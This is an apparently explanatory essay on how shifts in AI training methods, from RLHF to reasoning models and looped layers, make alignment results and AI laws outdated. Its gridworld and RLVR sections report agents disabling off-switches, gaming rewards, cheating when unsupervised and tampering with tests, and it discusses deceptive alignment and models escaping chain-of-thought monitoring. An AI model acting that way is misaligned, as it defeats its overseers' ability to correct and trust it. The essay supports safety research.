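# How paradigm shifts in AI make alignment results and AI regulations out of date

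## What a paradigm shift is and how it makes safety work out of date

A paradigm in technology is the prevailing way of building and using a kind of system. Around 2020, the paradigm in artificial intelligence (AI) was to train ever larger language models on ever more text. By 2025, it was to train such models further, by trial and error, on problems with checkable answers. A paradigm shift is a change from one such way to another. In the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's stronger sense, a scientific paradigm also includes the standards by which scientists judge a theory, so people on either side of a shift may struggle to compare their results at all. A change in a laboratory's training method is less drastic, because engineers can still read the older results and check, one by one, whether they apply to the newer systems.

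The check matters for both alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and to find out when they do not, and AI regulation, which puts duties on the companies that build or sell these systems. Both rest on assumptions about how AI systems are built, such as the assumption that a model learns only from text, or that its danger grows with the amount of computation used to train it. When developers change their methods, such an assumption can fail, and the result or rule that rested on it becomes less useful. We can call this loss depreciation, and it is often gradual and seldom total. Repair is anything that restores the usefulness, such as a new experiment, a new guideline or an amendment to a statute.

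### From predicting text to looping layers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. During this stage, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. For years, developers made models stronger mainly by enlarging this stage. They measure the computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication.

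After pretraining alone, a language model continues a text, which is different from answering a question well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) narrows the gap. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training tunes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. The request has no single correct answer, so the score has to reflect clarity and helpfulness. OpenAI brought RLHF to the public with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, from the newsletter Interconnects, calls RLHF "necessary, but not sufficient" for ChatGPT.

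Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. When the task is to add up all primes below 20, a few lines of code compare the model's final answer with 77 and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs. Developers sample many answers to each question, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat. Lambert describes hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, compared with one or two in ordinary instruction tuning.

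This training produces reasoning models, which are language models that have learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The working is ordinary text, called the chain of thought. Raschka, who writes on the architecture of language models, gives the example of a model looking for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It writes down 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. On hard problems, the chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters anyone could download, and the whole industry soon adopted the method. Because people can read a chain of thought, safety researchers gained, almost by accident, a new way to study what a model is doing. They use the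 word "monitorability" for how well a reader can tell this from the chain of thought.

Letting a model work longer is one form of inference scaling, which means getting better results by using more computation when the model is in use (at "inference") instead of during training. Another form is sampling many answers to a question and selecting among them. Inference scaling and RLVR arrived together in o1, but they are separate techniques. As Interconnects points out, using more computation at inference makes a correct answer more likely with any model. Researchers compare such improvements with bigger training runs by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect.

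Recurrent depth is the newest item in the chronology. A conventional model is a stack of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that today's leading models have around 100. The model passes its internal state up the stack once and then must output a token. If a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some text and start again from the bottom with that text as input. A model with recurrent depth sends its internal state back through some of the same layers before it outputs a token.

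Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a small one, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the input into a list of numbers, *e*. A block of four layers, *R*, then updates an internal state *s* over and over:

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Two last layers convert the final state into a prediction of the next token. With 32 rounds, the model's eight layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The team varied the number of rounds at random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose the number later. Accuracy on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight rounds, while school mathematics and programming gained from more. The intermediate states can't be read as prose. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) distinguishes between using inference compute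 in token space, on longer written reasoning, and in latent space, on these unwritten states.

Looping saves memory because the repeated layers share parameters, but how much computation it saves is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026 that held compute per token, parameters and memory roughly equal. In that comparison, looping reduced training compute by about 7% to 18%.

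OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, days after the news site The Information reported that it used recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a post, which Raschka reprints, that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. That doesn't quite confirm that Astra loops its layers, since OpenAI could have added more ordinary layers instead. Raschka called looping highly likely but unofficial, while Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published some weeks later, treats it as fact. Astra still writes out a chain of thought, and Raschka classes it as a reasoning model trained with RLVR. For now it looks like a change of design within the reasoning-model paradigm, so it has a weaker claim than o1 to a place in the chronology. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics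 for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls recurrence in depth a "newer paradigm" of latent reasoning, which may prove right if later models loop much more.

None of these ideas was new when it reached the market. Researchers looped transformer layers in 2018 and were rewarding language models for correct answers in 2022. Lambert thinks that o1 and R1 mainly changed the order and weight of the training stages. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI saw in mid-2023 that it could scale the training of reasoning models, more than a year before outsiders had one to study. So a shift has several possible dates. The release of a leading product is the most useful one for judging safety work, because from then on the old assumption has to hold for systems that people use. By that measure, o1 came 22 months after ChatGPT, and Astra came 24 months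 after o1. The earlier dates show how much warning was available. For example, Geiping and colleagues published their looped model 19 months before Astra.

### Four ways in which work ages

A paradigm shift can make safety work out of date by making one of its assumptions false. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for monitoring a model's written reasoning because in standard transformers, the usual design of language models, long serial reasoning has to pass through the written text. The most severe harms probably require long planning, so the plan should appear where a monitor can read it. Doubling a transformer's depth would only weaken this assumption, but a model that could loop a thousand times between tokens would make it false.

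*A rule's scope misses new systems or catches the wrong ones.* Suppose a law covered only models above a certain number of parameters. It would count Geiping and colleagues' model as 3.5 billion parameters however often the model looped, though at its highest settings it uses as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. The training-compute thresholds in European and American law (10^25 and 10^26 FLOP) would count looping during training, but not the computation users spend at inference. Both kinds of rule would sort systems by a quantity that tracks danger less well than before. Lawmakers and companies can instead use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards, but they would then depend on tests for that ability.

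*Its question stops mattering.* Under RLHF, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so that its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. One safety question is how far training can go before this happens. A checker that compares an answer with 77 leaves no reward model to exploit, though a badly written checker causes other problems. Lambert reports that most RLVR set-ups for mathematics and code don't use a reward model. Older findings about reward models remain true, but a developer has no use for them at this stage of training. Reasoning models also go through a good deal of RLHF, so the question still matters, but less than it did.

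*A better method or a harder test replaces the old one.* On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier scores on the test may still be correct, but it can hardly distinguish Astra from a stronger successor, so comparing the two would require harder problems. Tests of dangerous abilities can become outdated in the same way.

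A piece of work can become outdated in more than one of these ways. For example, a threshold may rest on a premise that has become false and also fail to cover the systems that matter most.

### Paradigm shifts, steady progress and repeal

A test like FrontierMath can stop being useful even without a paradigm shift. Models of the same kind as before, with more data and computation, would probably have exhausted it eventually. Steady progress of this sort calls for a different remedy than a paradigm shift does. Test writers can plan for scores to rise, but a new way of building models may break an assumption that nobody had thought to write down.

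A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the work would still have aged if developers had only scaled up their existing method. Research on reward models mostly would not have. For reading the chain of thought, the answer is mixed. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and many of the experts Kahn interviewed worry about where looped designs will lead. Pachocki, who has an obvious interest in the matter, gives reasons that have little to do with looping. He says models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more without writing anything down because pretraining has improved. Later experiments support both explanations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better text prediction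 after pretraining and some architecture changes both improved reasoning without a chain of thought.

Pachocki would take the objection further. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, which would make a paradigm shift little more than the moment when steady progress becomes visible. The ideas behind o1 had been around for a long time, which gives this view some support. But a safety argument depends on particulars, such as whether a reward model exists or whether reasoning passes through text, and those can change within one product release even if computing power grows smoothly.

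Repeal for political reasons is easier to distinguish from depreciation caused by a paradigm shift. A new government can revoke an order while all its technical premises still hold, and the revocation is then no evidence about how well the order would have lasted. A rule whose premise has failed can also stay in force for years because nobody has the votes or the time to change it. Any comparison between a law and a research result should therefore count only the depreciation caused by the paradigm shift and exclude the effects of politics and steady progress.

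### Four questions for every case

To compare a theorem, a monitoring technique and a statute, one needs the same facts about each.

1. **Which assumption failed?** Authors and legislators often leave it unstated, and then it has to come out of how the argument or the rule works.
2. **How long after publication or enactment did it fail?** The clock starts when researchers publish or a legislature enacts, even if legal duties begin later, and it stops when a developer releases a system for which the assumption no longer holds. If a small research model broke the assumption earlier, that date counts as warning.
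3. **What survived?** A law's duties may outlast the threshold that decides who owes them, and a method may go on working for older systems or for one stage of training.
4. **How long did repair take?** This clock runs from the failure to the new experiment, guideline or amendment. Where no repair has come, the figure is a minimum that grows every month.

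## Safety research for reinforcement learning agents, before language models

In the second half of the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to grow out of reinforcement learning agents that start with no knowledge of their surroundings. Such an agent chooses actions in a game or simulated world, receives a number called the reward, and over many steps learns to choose the actions that bring more of it. The method had already produced strong players of Atari video games and Go, so it seemed reasonable to prepare for stronger agents of the same kind. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day.

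Much of the safety work at the time concerned the reward. A designer has to write the reward as a formula, which may leave out something that matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, including unwanted side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

### Interruptions and incomplete rewards

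Even a correct reward can teach an agent the wrong behavior if people sometimes interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which leaves it with a reward of 0. The robot therefore averages 0.5 for outdoor work and learns to stay inside, although its owner cares more about the boxes outdoors. Another agent might learn to disable its off button.

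Their remedy was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, outside the task it is learning. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns in the long run to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an algorithm passes depends on a detail of how it learns. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, which brings a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, they move the estimate towards a target:

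Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), over all possible next actions *a*′

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), for the next action *a*′ that the agent really takes

If an operator forces an agent that learns with Sarsa into a poor action, its estimate of future reward falls, and it starts to avoid places where people interrupt it. Q-learning's estimate assumes the agent will take the best next action, so the interruption doesn't lower it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof for Q-learning requires a finite world in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. MIRI welcomed the result in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building AI that lets people correct it.

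*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents interruptibility and seven other safety problems as games on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Each game has a visible reward, from which the agent learns, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want. A game poses a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. In a robustness problem, the agent may still perform badly even though its reward matches what the designers want.

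In the boat race, for example, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as many points as racing. In another game, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of the episodes, but the hidden score always subtracts the 30 points. In a third, the agent earns points for tomato plants that look watered, and it can put a bucket over its head so that they all look watered.

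The team trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to cheat by moving back and forth on the boat-race track, taking the shortcut when the supervisor was away and using the bucket. A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its off-switch. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted, though only after the team made a small change to the code. On a robustness test, in which a bridge across a lava lake moved by one cell after training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5, and some agents ran straight into the lava.

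Judging an agent by a score it cannot see may seem unfair, and Leike and colleagues agreed that these algorithms had no means of solving the specification problems. They defended the approach on the grounds that designers will leave things out of real rewards too. They thought specification deserved priority over robustness, because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They offered the games only as "minimal safety checks". Success would show little, but an algorithm that failed on a small grid would probably fail in a harder setting.

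### Learning the reward from people

A designer who cannot write down the right reward might still recognise good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this idea. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the clips people prefer, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. These steps run at the same time, so people continue to compare clips of new behaviour as the agent learns.

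If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

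With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences mean little. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no official reward, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

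Human feedback was affordable because people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They also found that when they collected all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The predictor had been trained only on early behaviour and had learned only part of the goal.

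*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method by adding human demonstrations. Its agents beat an imitation baseline on seven of nine games but, as in the earlier work, sometimes exploited errors in the learned reward. *Parenting* (2019) used human input to train agents in the gridworlds. After 50 queries with the supervisor present, the agent still behaved optimally in 96 of 100 trials when the supervisor was gone.

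### Horses, automobiles and prosaic AI

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier questioned whether such work would last, shortly after attending a safety workshop organised by the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of the field. He was discussing "mid-term" research, which studies systems somewhat stronger than those of the day, and he gave the gridworlds as one example. Supporters of this research hoped it would also help against the dangers of superintelligence. Gauthier argued that this hope assumes the way of building AI will stay the same until those dangers arrive.

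Gauthier used horses as an analogy. In the 1890s more than 100,000 horses moved people and freight around New York, and their waste threatened public health. A planner could imagine fewer horses or better cleaning. Cars then removed the waste problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody in the horse era could have foreseen, let alone solved. Cars also run people over, as horses did, but airbags and stop lights have little in common with the old protections against runaway horses. A paradigm shift in AI could likewise remove the problem that safety researchers were working on, or leave the problem in place but make their solution useless. Gauthier called this a paradigmatic gap.

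Gauthier recorded several replies from readers of his draft. Some suggested that safety research might itself bring about the next paradigm. He thought this possible, but would call most such research ordinary improvement of machine learning. Others expected mid-term work to carry over. He agreed about the most philosophical parts of that work but remained unconvinced about the rest.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the preference experiment, had argued the opposite in November 2016. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, most likely with reinforcement learning. He thought its chance of more than 10% was high enough to make it a priority, since nobody knew how to align such a system. He added that it might come soon, leaving less time to prepare, and that even if AGI did need a new idea, it would probably still use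 many of the same techniques.

Christiano also argued that there is a limit to how much researchers lose by not knowing which of several designs will win. If the most likely design has probability *p*, they can work on that one, and their work will apply with probability *p*. Knowing the winner in advance would therefore make them at most 1/*p* times as productive, or four times if *p* is a quarter. Some colleagues at MIRI thought prosaic AGI was impossible to align. He replied that strong evidence of this would also be valuable, because it would show that safety depended on coordination between developers. He was more hopeful that prosaic AGI could be aligned, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists this among his reasons for optimism.

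The two arguments differ on whether researchers can name the likely designs. The 1/*p* limit is reassuring only if at least one design on the list has a good chance. A planner in the 1890s who listed ten kinds of street cleaning would have left out the right answer, and Gauthier suspected that AI researchers were in the same position. Christiano would reply that there are few large design choices and that most alignment proposals depend only weakly on the details.

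### Gauthier's assumptions in 2026

Gauthier named nine features of machine learning that might not last. He expected most of them to be obsolete "within decades", so eight years is early to judge that prediction.

| Assumption in 2018 | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system, then deploy it | They still release trained models, though inference scaling moves more of the work to the time of use | Held |
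| Reinforcement learning, in a world that moves in discrete steps | It shrank to a finishing stage under RLHF and became central again with reasoning models | Fell and came back |
| Data come from a stable source, each example independent of the others | This roughly describes pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the model's own changing behaviour produces the data | Held in part |
| An agent chooses from a fixed list of actions | A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, which together can express almost any instruction | Held in form only |
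| The designer specifies what each action does | A model that writes and runs code can have effects that nobody listed | Fell |
| Learning works by many small adjustments that reduce error | Pretraining and RLVR both work this way | Held |
| A fixed set of parameters stores what the system has learned | This is still the core of a language model, with documents and tools as additions | Held |
| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Pretraining put one general objective in their place, and RLVR brought back tasks with their own checkers | Fell and came back |
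| Probabilistic inference is a framework for learning | Models assign probabilities to tokens, but developers seldom design them as explicit reasoners about probability | Held loosely |

Only one assumption failed completely, and several of the other judgements depend on how strictly one reads the original. Christiano's view has held up better so far, because today's systems learn by methods that a researcher in 2016 would recognise and have become far more capable without a new theory of intelligence.

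But the list omits the assumption whose failure mattered most, which was that agents start from scratch. The agents of 2017 did, whereas a pretrained language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it receives its first reward. It can read an instruction and often guess what its author wants. Gauthier was right that the important change would be hard to name in advance, even though most of the assumptions he listed still held.

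### Old results that regained value

Preference learning carried over to language models almost unchanged because it depended on little that was specific to the old paradigm. It requires a system that produces behaviour, a person who can compare two samples, and a way to train on the result. In RLHF for language models, people compare written answers instead of video clips, and the reward predictor is called a reward model. ChatGPT, which was trained with this method, was released to the public 65 months after the Atari experiments. The method has the same weakness in language models, which can exploit a reward model's errors much as the Pong agent exploited what its predictor had missed.

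The proof about interruptions has held up less well. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and Leike and colleagues had already classed policy gradients, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without modification. A language model also can't try every possible continuation of every possible text infinitely often, as the proof requires. People still want AI systems that don't resist being switched off, but the theorem doesn't cover these models, as Gauthier feared might happen.

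While the most capable systems learned mainly by predicting text, the worry that an agent would pursue a badly written reward seemed outdated. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* claimed that existing arguments gave almost no evidence that pretraining plus RLHF would eventually become intrinsically unsafe, but it explicitly excluded systems that developers train to be autonomous agents. The essay is one writer's view and doesn't show how much research people abandoned. Its exclusion was justified, though, because when o1 appeared, reinforcement learning on explicit rewards became central again, as did the question of what those rewards leave out.

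By 2026 researchers were using the gridworlds to study language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) put agents into five of the gridworlds without telling them which actions were dangerous. In one, pushing a box straight down earns 45 points on the visible score but 35 on the hidden score, while a careful detour earns 43 on both.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented the games to language models as grids of text. With no training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini used the old boat-race cheat and kept stepping back and forth even after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. In the supervisor game, it averaged 28 visible points and 13 hidden ones. They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. These models did badly on both scores before training,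 but afterwards the two larger ones earned about 22 visible points in the boat race and almost no hidden points, while a good racer earns about 50 hidden points. The gap therefore came from the training, although the 14-billion-parameter run stopped early for lack of money.

The failure was the same as in 2017, but Çağatan and Zhao trace it to a different cause. The older agents moved at random until they learned, whereas a language model understands the grid at once, heads for the nearest reward and never tries the better route. Finer-grained feedback, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves didn't help. A fix for the older agents' random exploration would not have addressed this problem, so the test has remained more useful than any particular fix would have.

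The prompts also did not state the goal. When the two researchers told one large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They conclude that vague instructions are not the main cause of the failure, because a reasoning version of the model scored 48 without being told. But comparing two different models can't settle this, and the 31-point gain suggests that ambiguity explains a good part of the first model's failure. The researchers also leave open whether the results transfer to agents that use tools or write code.

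The new experiments partly support the 2017 argument for putting specification first. Training largely solved the moving lava bridge, where visible reward matches real performance, but not the boat race, where they differ. An exception was another robustness game, in which most of the trained models treated water as the goal and learned to drown quickly, because a short episode loses fewer points than a long one.

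The gridworlds assumed an agent that starts from scratch, and that assumption held for 60 months, until ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning became central again 22 months later, and the two new studies followed 19 and 21 months after that. The original software could already display the games as text, but researchers had lacked a reason to use them. Calling the gridworlds obsolete would have been reasonable in 2023, but wrong within three years.

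## Safety plans that assumed models only predict text

A language model that has only been pretrained predicts the next token. Any goals in its output belong to the people or characters it imitates, and it can write a general's speech and the enemy general's reply equally well. From 2022 to 2024, some alignment researchers hoped that powerful AI would remain similar to this kind of system. They called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, to distinguish what the model does from what a character wants.

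People had long worried that an agent with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Models that only predict text offered hope of avoiding this, because pretraining gives a model no such reason. It scores each prediction separately, on text that people have already written, so the model can't raise its score by steering events or by making later text easier to predict.

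### How to use a predictor safely

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might get useful work from a model that only predicts text. It compares a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show, where the camera is the whole process by which text reaches the internet and then the training data. The model treats a prompt as text that exists, and continues it with whatever is likely in a world that contains that text. For example, a prediction that starts from someone finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow has to assume that the treasure is there today. Someone who wants good research from the model would therefore write a prompt that good research would plausibly follow.

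They tried this on GPT-3.5. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, as a real article with that heading probably would. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it produced text announcing a full solution, followed by a generic outline. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

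Asking a model for work far beyond today's researchers is also risky, because such work may be more likely to come from an advanced AI than from a person. A good predictor might therefore imitate an AI, possibly a hostile one. Hubinger and colleagues proposed asking the model only for work that humans would produce in a world without such AIs. This limits the model to what some conceivable human could produce, which they thought was enough for slightly superhuman work on problems such as AI safety.

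Hubinger and colleagues based much of their case on the simplicity of prediction as a goal. They worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other goal behaves well during training so that training doesn't change that goal. They expected this to be more likely when the intended goal is much harder to specify than a rival one. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated to specify even for a model that understands the world perfectly, whereas "predict the next token" requires very little beyond that understanding. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and it gives a model only a weak reason to work out its own situation. But people plan, so a model that predicts people well must contain some mechanism for planning, and Hubinger and colleagues warned that later reinforcement learning could lead the model to use that mechanism for its own planning.

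Nadav Brandes made a less technical version of the case in April 2023. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* proposes keeping models at about the level of GPT-4 and building stronger systems by chaining many calls to them. Each call would be opaque, but information would pass between calls in English, which a person or another model could check for hidden plans or gaps in logic. Brandes also expected imitation to keep abilities near the human level. Training a chess program to predict human moves, unlike training it to win, gives little reward for playing better than people.

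He predicted developers would soon find that chained systems work better if the underlying model is trained to communicate well with its future self, and he worried that such training would reward agency. That is a fair description of what o1 did 17 months later. A reader who returned to the essay called it somewhat wrong about agency for a different reason, because people had deliberately built agents around language models.

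### The pull towards human text

By the time Hubinger and colleagues wrote their paper, RLHF had already made ChatGPT more than a predictor. They suggested that RLHF might only select among texts the pretrained model could have written, much as a prompt does. They called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and considered it plausible but uncertain.

The usual formula for RLHF gives the hypothesis some support. Training looks for the model π that maximises

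E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, *r* is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, as the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it rises as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ would rarely write. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

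For any one prompt, the best possible π multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Suppose the reference model cheats on a task 1% of the time, and cheating earns one more unit of reward than any honest answer. Training multiplies the original odds of cheating, 1 to 99, by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If β is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and the trained model cheats about 2.7% of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the model cheats about 99.6% of the time. It cheats half the time when β is about 0.22. The reward is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the strength of the penalty.

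The result also depends on how often the reference model cheats. If it cheated only once in a million answers, a β of 0.1 would raise the rate to about 2%, but a β of 0.05 would raise it above 99%.

Hubinger and colleagues drew on Korbak and colleagues' observation that this formula has the form of a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A stronger penalty makes the update smaller, and removing the penalty amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth. On this reading, a model after RLHF is still a predictor, updated on evidence about the text it should produce.

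It is less clear which fact the model has learned. Rewarding helpfulness could teach it "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both would earn the same score. The proof also describes an optimum that real training may never reach. Hubinger and colleagues noted that after reinforcement learning, models often settle on one kind of high-scoring answer and stop producing others that are just as good, which the proof does not predict. The proof also no longer applies if developers stop training early instead of using an explicit penalty, though Hubinger and colleagues thought the practical difference might be small.

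RLVR keeps the first half of the formula and replaces *r* with the checker's verdict *v*, either 1 or 0:

E[*v*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Developers often make β very small here or drop the second term, because they want the model to reason in ways that the pretrained model seldom would. According to Lambert, behaviour that works only occasionally in the base model becomes reliable. The same mechanism can reinforce cheating. If a programming problem is too hard for the model, every honest attempt scores 0, while an answer that tampers with the tests scores 1. This is the one-unit advantage in the example, and there may be almost nothing pulling the model back towards human text.

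Hubinger and colleagues recommended bounded rewards as a safeguard because they limit how far an update can go. A checker's reward is bounded, but the bound gives little protection when β is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, the odds can still shift by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 22,000 in the example.

### The case against o1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, 19 months after *Conditioning Predictive Models* appeared. Abram Demski, an alignment theorist, responded with *o1 is a bad idea* (2024). He thought GPT-4 had turned out better for safety than he would have predicted. Asked for a plan to make paperclips, it doesn't propose converting the solar system into them, and when someone wants help with taxes, it is "basically" trying to help. It had absorbed ordinary human concepts without anyone having to define them. Demski argued that these concepts were rough copies and that hard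 optimisation might break them. In his view, o1 relied more on reinforcement learning and so moved the field back towards needing developers to specify the right values exactly.

Demski also expected models to lose a weak kind of transparency. When a prompt tells GPT-4 to reason step by step, it processes its own reasoning roughly as it would any other English text. But o1's training rewards whatever text leads to better answers. That can be better reasoning, but it can also be odd phrasings that happen to help the model or, in principle, a private language.

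Brandes came to a similar view in December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3. He accepted RLHF, which he thought mostly makes models more helpful without making them much more capable. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), he objected to "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems. He argued that it favours planning ahead, because each token earns credit for everything that follows, and that it no longer keeps models near human level. He also argued that it weakens the case for reading the chain of thought, because training rewards the final result whatever the reasoning looks like.

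One participant in the discussion asked why the argument about planning didn't apply to RLHF, which also scores whole answers. Brandes replied that strategy helps much more in solving a hard problem than in writing a paragraph to please a reader. That seems right, but it means the two methods differ only in degree, and how much they differ depends on which tasks developers choose.

### Replies from people who preferred reasoning models

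Some readers thought that o1 might make safety easier. The most developed reply, in the thread under Brandes's essay, compares two models that have to learn modular addition, such as 6 + 2 mod 5 = 3. A large model learns to give the answer at once. A small one can't, so its developers reward it for working through the problem in writing until it performs as well as the large one. A person can then read how the small model gets its answers. Since it failed before it learned to write out the steps, it probably relies on them. Developers can test this by inserting plausible errors into the reasoning and seeing whether the answers get worse. They can also paraphrase the text at intervals to disrupt any hidden code.

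The reply concludes that, for a given level of ability, a weak model that reasons at length in writing is better than a strong one that reasons internally. Brandes objected to holding ability fixed. He argued that reinforcement learning makes models more capable, so the real choice is between a weaker system and a stronger one, and he preferred the weaker. He also pointed out that chaining plain language models gives readable reasoning without reinforcement learning. His opponent doubted that chained models would ever be good enough to compete. Brandes more or less agreed, but he saw their weakness as an advantage.

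The reply also predicted that reasoning models would reduce the incentive to build larger base models, so that models would do more of their thinking in writing that people could read. Developers have since built both reasoning models and larger base models. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models now solve more without writing anything down, so the small model in the example has become more like the large one. This doesn't refute the comparison between models of equal ability, but that comparison no longer describes the choice developers made.

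Another commenter did not call o1 safe but thought that Brandes's concerns did not fully apply to it yet, because its training rewarded correct answers and not actions in the world. Brandes expected that distinction to disappear soon, and it did as developers began to train models on long tasks with tools, which are graded by what an agent has done to a set of files.

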